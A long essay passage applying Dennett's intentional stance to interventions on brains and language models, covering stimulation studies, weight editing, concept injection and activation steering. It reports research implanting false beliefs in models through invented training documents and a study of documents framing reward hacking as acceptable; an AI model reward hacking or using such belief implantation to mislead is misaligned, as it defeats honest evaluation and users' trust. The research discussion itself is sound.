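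A forecaster who knew only that the mouse was now hungry could have predicted that it would eat and would prefer food to water. But the light might have triggered eating as a reflex, so again we should look for further predictions. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?*, a review of this research, reports that animals with these neurons switched on will also perform learned actions to get food, and that they find the stimulation unpleasant if there is no food. We would expect both findings if the animals were hungry, but neither if the light only triggered a chewing reflex.

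Some effects are harder to foresee. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that activating AGRP neurons made well-fed mice less anxious. Many people would have guessed the opposite. But mice that had gone without food for 24 hours were also less anxious, so the forecaster was right to describe the mouse as hungry. Her mistake was about what hunger does to mice, which someone who had kept hungry mice might have known.

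Researchers can ask people what the stimulation did. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the right parietal cortex, patients reported a strong intention and desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. Stimulation on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, but recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

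This case is less favorable to everyday psychology than it first appears. We can predict that someone who intends to move his hand will say so, but the patients' reports were the only evidence of their intentions, so predicting those reports is no achievement. A better prediction is that he will move his hand, since people who intend a simple movement and are free to make it usually do. But the patients who believed they had moved had not actually done so. "He has an urge to move his hand" would be a safer description because people often resist urges, but it predicts less.

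Stimulating another area, the premotor cortex, had almost the reverse effect. The patients' mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied it. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports a related experiment in which patients performed a hand task during surgery and described how it was going. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or a sensory area stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that they had stopped. A forecaster who knew that a patient was unaware his hand had stopped could predict that he would report no trouble. But she could not have predicted from anything he believed or wanted which of the two areas, when stimulated, would make him unaware.

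### Which state results and what follows from it

To predict behavior after a physical change in mental terms, a forecaster has to work out what mental state the change will produce and then what someone in that state will do. Everyday psychology is mostly silent on the first question and often informative on the second. In symbols, if I is an intervention, s a possible resulting state and b some behavior, then

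$$\Pr(b \mid I) = \sum_s \Pr(b \mid s)\,\Pr(s \mid I)$$

Everyday psychology provides estimates of Pr(b | s), the chance of the behavior given the state. The forecaster usually has to ask a scientist for Pr(s | I), the chance that the intervention will produce the state. Suppose, for illustration, that a monkey watches dots with no overall direction and answers "up" 70% of the time if the current makes it see more upward motion and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The current worked as intended at 29 of 62 sites, or about 47%. If we ignore the one site where it worked in reverse, a forecaster who knows only that someone will stimulate the monkey should put the chance of "up" at about 59%, while one who knows the current has produced the state should put it at 70%.

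We do know that some physical changes produce particular states, such as that missing lunch makes people hungry and drinking alcohol makes them reckless. But we learned this from experience and could not have deduced it from the idea of a rational agent. Nobody has comparable everyday experience of what happens when someone damages a particular patch of cortex or clamps a particular feature.

The equation also assumes that the intervention affects behavior only through the state. This may not hold for Desmurget's patients, since an intention that arises in the ordinary way usually leads to movement, and the one produced by the electrode did not. Pure alexia raises a different problem, because we may have no ordinary name for the state. In such cases, a correct account of the physical change gives the forecaster nothing to reason from.

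The lesion analogy therefore gives defenders of the first position only part of the excuse they want. They can fairly say that attributing beliefs to Claude 3 Sonnet never implied anything about what would happen if someone clamped one of its millions of features. But a forecaster who was told that the clamped model was preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge could predict that it would bring the bridge into its advice on spending $10 and into its love story. If she failed to predict this, the comparison with brain lesions would not excuse her, because we can often predict what people will do once we know what a brain injury has led them to believe or want.

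### Where language models differ from brains

Steering resembles weak electrical stimulation more than it resembles a stroke, but even this comparison breaks down in several places.

A steered or clamped model goes back to normal as soon as the researcher stops, but brains adapt. Newsome and colleagues also used a toxin to destroy a small part of the motion area in monkeys, which then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction on the affected side. With daily practice, they were back to normal within a week. Fetsch and colleagues found that stimulated monkeys adapted too. They began to choose the stimulated direction less often on all trials, which reduced their errors when the current was on and added errors when it was off. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over between separate conversations. A researcher can therefore give it the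 same prompt with and without the clamp, and be more confident than a neuroscientist that the clamp caused any difference.

Anthropic clamped the bridge feature far above any level that ordinary text was known to produce, whereas the weak current had the same effect on the monkeys as a modest change in the dots. Fetsch and colleagues note that even weak stimulation produces patterns of activity unlike those of normal vision. Mental description could still predict the monkeys' bets because they behaved as if they had seen something they could really have seen, so an unnatural cause does not by itself make such description useless. A researcher could look for a similar equivalent in a model by testing how much text about the bridge would change its answers as much as the clamp does. Bigelow and colleagues' equation already converts between steering strength and number of examples, within the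 range where it holds. But there may be no equivalent text for a feature at ten times its maximum.

Clamping also acts on every token, whatever the model reads or writes. The monkeys, by contrast, received the current only while the dots were visible, and it affected them only when the dots appeared in the right place. Ordinary beliefs weaken when we meet evidence against them, and *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional view that hunger lasts until eating restores certain hormones to their usual levels. But nothing in the prompt can lower a clamped feature. A forecaster who treats the clamped model as someone with a new belief should therefore be wary of predicting that it will change its mind. In this respect the model may be more like the patient whose doctor cannot convince her that she is paralyzed.

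Finally, researchers usually choose a feature because they think they know what it represents. A stroke has no such target, so defenders have a weaker excuse for failing to predict the result of clamping than that of a stroke. Newsome and colleagues also knew their target, because they recorded the neurons before stimulating them. But "upward" was nearly all they needed to know, since the monkey's task was to report a direction and it had only two answers. Activating the hunger neurons gave the mouse a motive, and we know roughly what an animal with that motive does. "Golden Gate Bridge" is only a topic, so a forecaster can't tell from the label whether the model will believe it is the bridge, want to visit it or just keep mentioning it. A surgeon can ask a patient which of these has happened, but it is much less clear how far we can trust a model's report about a concept that someone has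 placed in its activations.

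## Whether an inserted state behaves like a belief

The surgeons who stimulated patients' brains could not choose what the patients would come to want or believe, but Dennett imagined one who could. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), he supposes for the sake of argument that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a code and that a surgeon has learned to write in it. The surgeon rewires the brain of a man named Tom, as precisely as necessary, to give him the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. Later, in a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings. Tom mentions the brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

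In one version of the story, Tom is baffled. He can't recall a name or a face, he clearly remembers being an only child, and he takes back what he said. Dennett adds in "Mechanism and Responsibility" that if Tom is still mostly rational, the inserted belief can last only a moment after he notices it.

In another version, Tom answers that his brother is called Sam and tells stories about their childhood. The surgeon has inserted many beliefs and erased others, and Tom may not run into a contradiction for a long time. Tom might also supply the extra beliefs himself. Dennett credits Joan Straumanis with pointing out evidence that a patient might unconsciously invent beliefs that reconcile the new one with the old. When Dennett retold the story in *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, the invented brother was Alfonso, a taxi driver with a wife and two children.

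In the remaining version, Tom knows nothing about his brother but insists that the brother exists. When friends remind him of his childhood, he says, "I am an only child and have an older brother living in Cleveland."

### Why one sentence is not enough

Dennett thinks that Tom has acquired a belief only if he also has other beliefs that support it. In the case where Tom contradicts himself, he has something more like a growth in the brain that makes him repeat a sentence. A forecaster who credited him with the belief would correctly predict only that he says the sentence. The forecaster would also expect him to invite his brother to his wedding, or at least to wonder why they never speak, and would be wrong.

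Dennett also argues that being ready to produce a sentence, even for money, does not amount to believing it. His example is a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, "Balzac was married in Berditchev". The line stuck in his memory, and he would answer "Berditchev" if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he doesn't count it among his beliefs.

The philosopher Antony Flew argued that whether someone believes something depends on what he is now disposed to do, however he came to be that way. Dennett replied that a belief is something the believer has endorsed because it fits with his other beliefs. But he allowed that an inserted network of beliefs could persist if it held up against contrary evidence. In practice, both would look at how Tom behaves after the operation.

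This complicates the defense that internal interventions fall outside the scope of the intentional stance. Dennett still treats Tom as a rational agent after a surgeon has rewired him. He predicts the effect of the rewiring by reasoning that a rational man who finds an unsupported thought about a brother will drop it. He stops treating Tom as rational only in the case where Tom contradicts himself. We can also use everyday psychology to check whether an intervention has produced a belief, by asking follow-up questions, setting tasks in which the belief would matter indirectly, and presenting evidence against it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes much the same view of language models, holding that the methods for checking whether a model has absorbed an implanted belief are essentially those for checking whether it holds an ordinary one.

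As with the limits on the stance's scope, a defender has to commit herself before she sees the results. If a state passes some of the tests, for example by guiding what a model does in several unrelated tasks, she should predict that it will usually pass the others. If inserted states passed and failed the tests at random, calling some of them beliefs would not help with prediction.

Dennett noticed that it is hard to tell whether someone holds a true belief rationally or obsessively, because there is no honest evidence against it to show them. Researchers therefore learn more by inserting a false belief and then challenging it, as most of the experiments on language models do.

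### Editing a stored fact

The closest thing to Tom's surgery is a direct edit to a model's weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that a model links a subject to a new object, such as the Eiffel Tower to Rome instead of Paris. At first, researchers mainly tested whether the edited model would state the new fact. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for what they called ripple effects, which are changes to other facts that the new one implies, such as the tower no longer being in France. They found that the editing methods of the time did not change such facts consistently.

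One reason may be that the old fact is still in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, leave the stored fact in place and work by distorting how the model's attention heads move information. The researchers used a few edits to train a sparse mask, which switches off a small part of the model. The mask then recovered the original answers for edited facts it had not been trained on. On this account, the edited model is like Tom would be if he still had all his memories of being an only child.

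We might expect such a Tom to catch himself if he stopped to think, and some models do. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that had learned edits such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". They sometimes used the new fact correctly when they answered immediately, but failed when they wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning would state the new fact, label it "fictional", and return to what the model had learned in its original training. This closely matches the first version of Tom's story. Models that wrote shorter reasoning had fewer chances to detect the conflict and changed their answers less often.

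A forecaster who treated these models as rational agents could have predicted this, because she would expect an agent with one strange belief and thousands of ordinary ones to trust the ordinary ones when they conflict. But she would have to know that the ordinary beliefs had survived the edit, and she could learn that only by testing the model or looking inside it.

### Facts that a model learns from documents

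In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a false belief and measured what they call belief depth. A deep belief affects the model's behavior in related tasks, survives challenge, and looks like genuine knowledge inside the model. These properties overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, but Slocum and colleagues put much more weight on behavior under pressure.

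They used 24 false facts, each with a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. Some were easy to accept, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried to give each fact to Llama 3.3 70B in these ways:

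- Prompting: another model wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Editing: they broke the description into single sentences and applied each with AlphaEdit, a more recent method of changing weights directly.
- Training on documents: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

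One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers made requests that didn't mention it. They asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally gave answers that fitted the false fact, except in practical tasks involving the most absurd facts, while edited models mostly did not. Document training could also change answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned the false law of gravity gave a different estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

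The researchers then tested whether the models would abandon the false fact when challenged. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, but models trained on documents mostly kept defending it, and they often tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. For example, Qwen3-32B mentioned the common recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F but still answered 450°F.

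The results from the edited models are the hardest to reconcile with a simple reading of Dennett. He says that a surgeon could insert one belief only by inserting many others that cohere with it. Slocum and colleagues inserted many related sentences and often succeeded in changing one aspect or consequence of a fact, but the model still failed to connect them. Storing many sentences separately is apparently not enough for having the corresponding beliefs. Dennett would largely expect this, because in the talk he denied that beliefs divide up the way sentences do.

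Document training comes closest to the Tom who can talk about Sam. But the scores may make the models look more coherent than they were. The researchers left out any answer if the judge could not tell which version of a fact it supported. They might therefore have excluded an answer that said cakes need 350°F and also 450°F, which is how the self-contradictory Tom would answer. Recent events were also an easy test of the method. The researchers had chosen surprising ones, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so even an unaltered model often treated it as more plausible that they hadn't happened.

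The models sometimes contradicted themselves between tasks. For example, a model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could correctly call the law false when researchers asked it to criticize a passage about gravity. Unlike Tom, who contradicts himself in a single sentence, this model did so only across separate requests. It might have two conflicting beliefs, or it might be going along with whatever each request seemed to assume.

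A model's resistance to challenge is also ambiguous evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues count it in favor of genuine belief, while Dennett would want to know whether good evidence could change the model's mind. If nothing could, the state would be closer to an obsession. To test this, researchers could challenge an implanted false claim and a true claim of similar plausibility with equally good arguments. If the model gave up the true claim more readily, its firmness about the false one would count against belief.

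Probing the models' internal states gave mixed results. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, and for most kinds of facts these probes classified the implanted statements as true and the real facts they replaced as false. They then trained stricter probes, this time on Llama 3.1 8B, to distinguish implanted falsehoods from both genuine knowledge and implanted truths. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model might store a fact differently without disbelieving it, for example because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

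### Whether documents inform a model

Training a model on 40,000 invented documents resembles deceiving a man with a forged document, which Dennett did not count as a short-circuit. The researcher chooses the texts, and the model learns from them through the kind of training that gave it most of its knowledge. With a direct edit, she computes the change to the weights that will produce the answer she wants. Training on documents is therefore closer to supplying information than editing is.

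The effect of plausibility supports this view. Models took on believable falsehoods more deeply than absurd ones, as we would expect of a reader who weighs a text against what he already knows. But a reader can ignore a document he thinks is forged, whereas training changes a model's weights whatever the model would have thought of the text. And when the researchers told the trained models that they had learned something false, the models' belief in it fell only slightly, less than a person's should on learning that his documents were forged.

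If a defender of the intentional stance says that document training informs the model, she has to accept its failures as failures within the scope of the stance. If she calls it a short-circuit, she can excuse the failures, but she has to explain why a method outside that scope produced the most belief-like results.

Prompting is the simplest way to give a model information, but it produced the shallower belief. Perhaps the model treats an assertion in a prompt as an instruction about how to talk, as an actor treats a script. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two methods by training a model on documents that begin with a list of the facts they assume, so that it learns to write as if any listed fact were true. Listing a new fact for this model worked better than prompting an ordinary one. But in long conversations, the belief still gave way more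 easily than one produced by training on documents about that fact alone.

Even training on documents may not give a belief all the consequences we would expect. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task properly, and models that learn to do it can start to misbehave in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. If the model had believed this, learning to hack should not have made it misbehave more generally, any more than a boxer becomes a thug by hitting people in the ring. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior, so the model may have learned to repeat what they said without applying it.

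### Concepts that researchers inject into the activations

A researcher can also steer a model toward a concept during a single answer and ask it whether it notices. Lindsey did this with several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025). He made a steering vector for each of 50 words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added one of the vectors while the model answered.

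The most successful models were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. At the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word and named the right concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below the 20% success rate. To check whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions to which the usual answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

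At low insertion strengths, the model usually did not detect the concept. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the output. With "vegetables", for example, the model produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At very high strengths, it often produced nonsense.

The model that reports an intruding thought resembles the Tom who catches himself, but Tom can reject the thought about a brother as false because he remembers being an only child. The concept "vegetables" is neither true nor false, so the model can notice only that the concept is out of place.

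In some cases the model may notice even less. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection but often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Neither gave any false alarms, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Tom could not behave like this, because he takes back his claim because of its content and so has to know that it concerned a brother.

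*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and asks what the detection consists of. The model might represent its own state and, in effect, notice that it is having an odd thought. Or it might only detect an irregularity and report it, as a driver might say that something is wrong with the car without knowing what. A critique mentioned in *Latent Introspection* (2026) favors the second explanation because it found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to the text. *Latent Introspection* itself strengthens the case that models detect something. The researchers steered Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of the conversation and still found signs of detection when they asked about it later, so the vector could not have been pushing the answer directly.

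The experiments also show why a forecaster should be careful with a model's denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the direction linked to refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The model named the right concept in only 24.1% of trials, well under half of those in which it detected something. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

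A model's claims about injected thoughts need the same care. Before any such training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, slightly more often than in trials with one. Another model, OLMo, first became able to distinguish the two kinds of trial when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

Another of Lindsey's experiments produced something like the invented taxi driver. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologized and called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. In one published case, the model then withdrew its reason as strange, moving from the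 second version of Tom's story back to the first.

A forecaster who knew about the injection could have predicted this, because the model had to judge whether it had intended to say "bread", and its earlier activations now contained misleading evidence that it had. Injecting the concept after the word had appeared did not have the same effect, which is what we would expect if the model was relying on a record of what it had been about to say.

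### Models that correct themselves while someone steers them

A model can also report a problem without being asked about it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated feature on every token. In one case, the feature concerned body positions, and Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though this one still included a stray reference to optics.

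Llama restarted in this way in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. This resembles the first version of Tom's story, but Dennett expected a rational Tom to drop the intruding belief as soon as he noticed it, and Llama did not openly correct itself in more than 90% of its steered responses. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed cases where a model returned to the subject without saying so.

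Llama could catch the mistake by reading its own words, without inspecting its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings that Llama had written under steering and gave them to an unsteered copy to continue. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, against 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. It also improved on the first attempt about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model.

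This would matter to Lindsey, who does not count it as introspection if a model works out its state from what it has already written, but it matters much less for the intentional stance. Tom, too, may wonder what he is saying only after he hears himself mention a brother. A forecaster can reason that the model wants to answer the question and can read its own text, so it has a reason to start again. She could also predict that a request to get back on track would help. When the researchers added one, the restart rate rose to 31.7%.

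Staying on the subject afterward is harder to explain, because the steering continues. In 447 cases of self-correction, the researchers kept the steering on and compared the model's answers after different openings. The answers scored an average of 8.7 with no opening text and 30.4 after an opening of the right length from an unsteered model. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5, so relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's wording or from some process inside the model that counteracts the steering. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero cut the rate of restarts by a quarter, so those features play some part in whether the model tries again.

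### Outcomes that Tom's story leaves out

Some models neither notice an inserted thought nor are taken in by it, though Dennett assumed that Tom would do one or the other. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and Opus 4.1 replied that it detected no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model said, but the model didn't report it, believe anything new, or contradict anything it had said before. Similarly, a person might hum a tune without noticing, and we would not call the tune a belief. A model that produces nonsense after a strong injection doesn't fit Dennett's story either, because Tom can hold a conversation even when he contradicts himself.

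Models can detect an intervention on their internal states and still be steered by it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to detect steering vectors. The best model detected steering in 95.5% of trials using concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms on trials without steering. On a test of factual questions, however, the trained models became 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering.

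Someone who reasoned about these models as she would about Tom would have expected the opposite, since a man who knows a surgeon has been tampering with his memories has good reason to distrust them. People can't always use such knowledge either. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but he can at least answer correctly when asked which is longer. Perhaps training taught the models to report steering without connecting the report to anything else they do. In that case, "someone is steering me" would be much like Tom's sentence about his brother, because the model can say it at the right moment but does not act on it.

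## How well mechanistic accounts predict the effects of interventions

The forecaster's mistake about models that had learned to detect steering counts against her method only if someone working from the models' internals could have predicted the result better. An engineer with the weights can always clamp a feature, run the model and read what it writes, but that is observing the result rather than predicting it. Comparing a forecast made from the intentional stance with an observed result would be unfair, so we need to know what researchers could have predicted about an intervention before they saw its result.

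In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, feature labels successfully predicted the effects of interventions. Templeton and colleagues based the labels only on the texts that activated each feature, and when they clamped features that were otherwise inactive, the topic of the output matched the label. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they tested one that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, which they labeled "transit infrastructure". When they clamped it to five times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge it otherwise would not have. The prediction could have failed, since a feature might help a model recognize bridges without affecting its output. However, the team had picked features that were easy to interpret, and it published a few examples rather than a success rate.

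The label also let them predict only a topic. A fuller forecast would cover the direction of the change in behavior, how strong the steering has to be, what else changes, and when the model's output stops making sense.

### Which way the behavior moves

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features in the same model, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers steered the model while it answered multiple-choice questions. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Both effects were in the direction one would predict from the features' labels.

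When researchers turned up a feature labeled "gender bias awareness", the model's gender bias score rose by 10%. Most of us would expect someone who is more aware of bias to show less of it, so a forecaster reasoning in mental terms would also have predicted the wrong direction. The label came from an automated summary of the texts that activated the feature, so it described the topic of those texts but not how the feature would affect the model's output.

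Wu and Arora's team tested labels on a much larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the published labels of features in two Gemma models. They steered the models toward each concept while the models followed ordinary instructions, and had another language model score the answers. Each answer got 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that was fluent and clearly about the concept but only loosely relevant would score

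$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{1}} = 1.5$$

Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. Steering with a difference of averages scored 0.239, and steering with the labeled autoencoder features scored 0.165. The steering methods even had help that a forecaster wouldn't have, because the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and used the best one for the other half.

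This benchmark measures how well a method controls the model, not how well it predicts the model's behavior, and a method can score badly because it makes the prose worse. Still, anyone who predicted from a feature's label that the model would work the concept sensibly into its answers would usually have been wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in a set of example texts. These features were much better at detecting the concepts than those chosen by label, but they also steered the model poorly, with a slightly lower score of 0.157.

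Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, because the automated system that wrote them tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by using labels from people. Users of the Stack Exchange forums tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. On the same benchmark, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, though prompting still worked better.

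Their method screened features by likely effect on the output, but leaving out this step made only a modest difference. So some labels based only on the texts that activate a feature can predict effects rather well. But they kept only the 50 best-matching features for each forum, out of about 131,000, so the result doesn't show that a typical label would predict as well.

### How much a vector will do

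Steering vectors work for some concepts and not others, and the same vector may work on one set of prompts and fail on another. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a warning sign in the activations from which a researcher builds the vector. Let μ be the steering vector, made in the usual way from the averages of two groups of texts. They compared its length with how widely the activations are scattered within each group:

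$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The two terms in the denominator are the total variances of the groups. The ratio is high when the groups form two tight clusters far apart and low when they overlap.

They calculated this ratio on half of each dataset. On the other half, they measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. Across six models and 38 datasets, the correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for a little over half of the variation in steepness. In artificial data where they knew the concept's true direction, the ratio was high mainly when the vector pointed close to it, which suggests that many weak vectors are just poor estimates. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether a well-separated vector would also leave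 the model's prose intact.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the model's own output stage to predict where steering would work. This stage normally receives only the last layer's activations, but a researcher can send it an earlier layer's activations and see which token it would pick. Billa measured how often that token was correct for various concepts, and expected steering to work where it often was. For naming continents, the token was correct up to 70% of the time, and steering changed the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in a Llama model. For odd and even numbers, it was correct less than 5% of the time, and steering typically did almost nothing.

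Across 24 such concepts, the rank correlation between this measure and the best steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. But Billa had designed these concepts to be comparable, with two possible answers each and similar prompts. Among concepts that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation fell to 0.18, which was not statistically significant. People who want to steer a model usually work with concepts that vary in these ways.

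Researchers can't use either measure to choose a steering strength. To study that choice, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and many strengths. Another model classified each answer as lacking the concept, successful (coherent and including the concept), or no longer a coherent answer to the prompt. As the strength rose, successes became more common and then rarer. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. Some concepts could be steered successfully over a wide range of strengths, while for others a small increase in strength changed the answers from lacking the concept to being incoherent.

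Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome. On concepts it had not seen, it scored about 0.7 on a measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight and where 1 is perfect. Researchers can use it to try many steering strengths without generating full answers. But the classifier needs the activations from the first few tokens the model writes while being steered, so it can predict the outcome only after the intervention has begun. The forecaster who expected Claude to suggest lunch had to make her prediction beforehand.

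She also had only a description to work from. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls predicting steerability from a description of the behavior alone a long-term aspiration. It would be unfair to fault the intentional stance for failing to predict how far a steering vector will shift a model's behavior, since nobody can yet predict this without examining activations.

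### Side effects

Adjusting Anthropic's 29 features often changed behavior outside what their labels described. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature also raised the model's age bias score by 13%. Turning up the anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while turning up a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that we can't always predict a feature's effects from the contexts in which it is active.

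In the case of abortion and immigration, someone who treated the model as a person with political opinions might have predicted better. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to respond to texts about immigration, but anyone familiar with American politics knows that opinions on the two issues tend to go together. Even so, that person would hardly have guessed that the anti-abortion feature would have more effect than the immigration feature.

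Side effects are common in other models too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, checking knowledge, mathematics, bias and willingness to refuse harmful requests as well as the intended effect. Any form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage elsewhere. When vectors made from English examples were used to steer answers to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often survived, but fluency and relevance suffered more than in English.

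The best attempt to forecast side effects is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which measured how steering three models toward each of 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, showing initiative and admitting uncertainty, affected the others. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant effect. For some pairs, the effect reversed depending on which behavior the model was steered toward. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The usual shortcut of checking how similar two steering directions are can't predict such reversals, because the similarity is the same whichever behavior is steered.

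Their forecasts used only ordinary, unsteered answers. From these they estimated how a change at the steered layer carries over to a layer four or five steps later, and trained a probe at the later layer to recognize each behavior. If v is the steering direction for behavior i, W the estimated carry-over and r the probe for behavior j, the forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j \rangle$$

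A positive number means that steering toward i should increase j, and a negative number means that it should reduce it.

The forecasts got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time for the 10% of effects they predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecasts were much weaker at ranking all the side effects of a new steering direction. Their average rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.35 and 0.39, while repeating the measurement gave 0.83 or more. They also did not predict the size of an effect in absolute terms. The behaviors that other steering directions had already disturbed most were a better guide to the largest effects, but researchers have to run those steering experiments first to identify them.

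These are real forecasts, and they beat chance by a useful margin. Ong and colleagues also tried predicting side effects from how similar the behaviors' written descriptions were, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.10. This doesn't quite test the intentional stance, because comparing wording is much cruder than asking what an assistant who wanted to be more thorough would do. As far as I know, nobody has asked human forecasters that question about the same 67 behaviors.

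### Where the model breaks down

We can see from the arithmetic of steering why it must break down eventually. Before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, a typical model rescales the stream to a standard length. Suppose a steering vector is k times as long as the original activations and at right angles to them. After rescaling, the part that still depends on the text has a length of

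$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

times the standard. With a vector as long as the activations, this is 0.71. With one ten times as long, it is about 0.1, and the next layer receives nearly the same numbers whatever the prompt was. This probably helps explain why Claude 3 Sonnet broke down at extreme settings.

Steering can cause problems well before that point. The later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and steering can create combinations of activations that no text would produce. Anthropic suggested that such states may be "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less relevant with every method whose strength they varied. In 2026, Fan and colleagues' classifier recognized 87% to 93% of the answers that would become incoherent, a higher share than for either of the other two outcomes,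 probably because the activations behind those answers were so visibly distorted.

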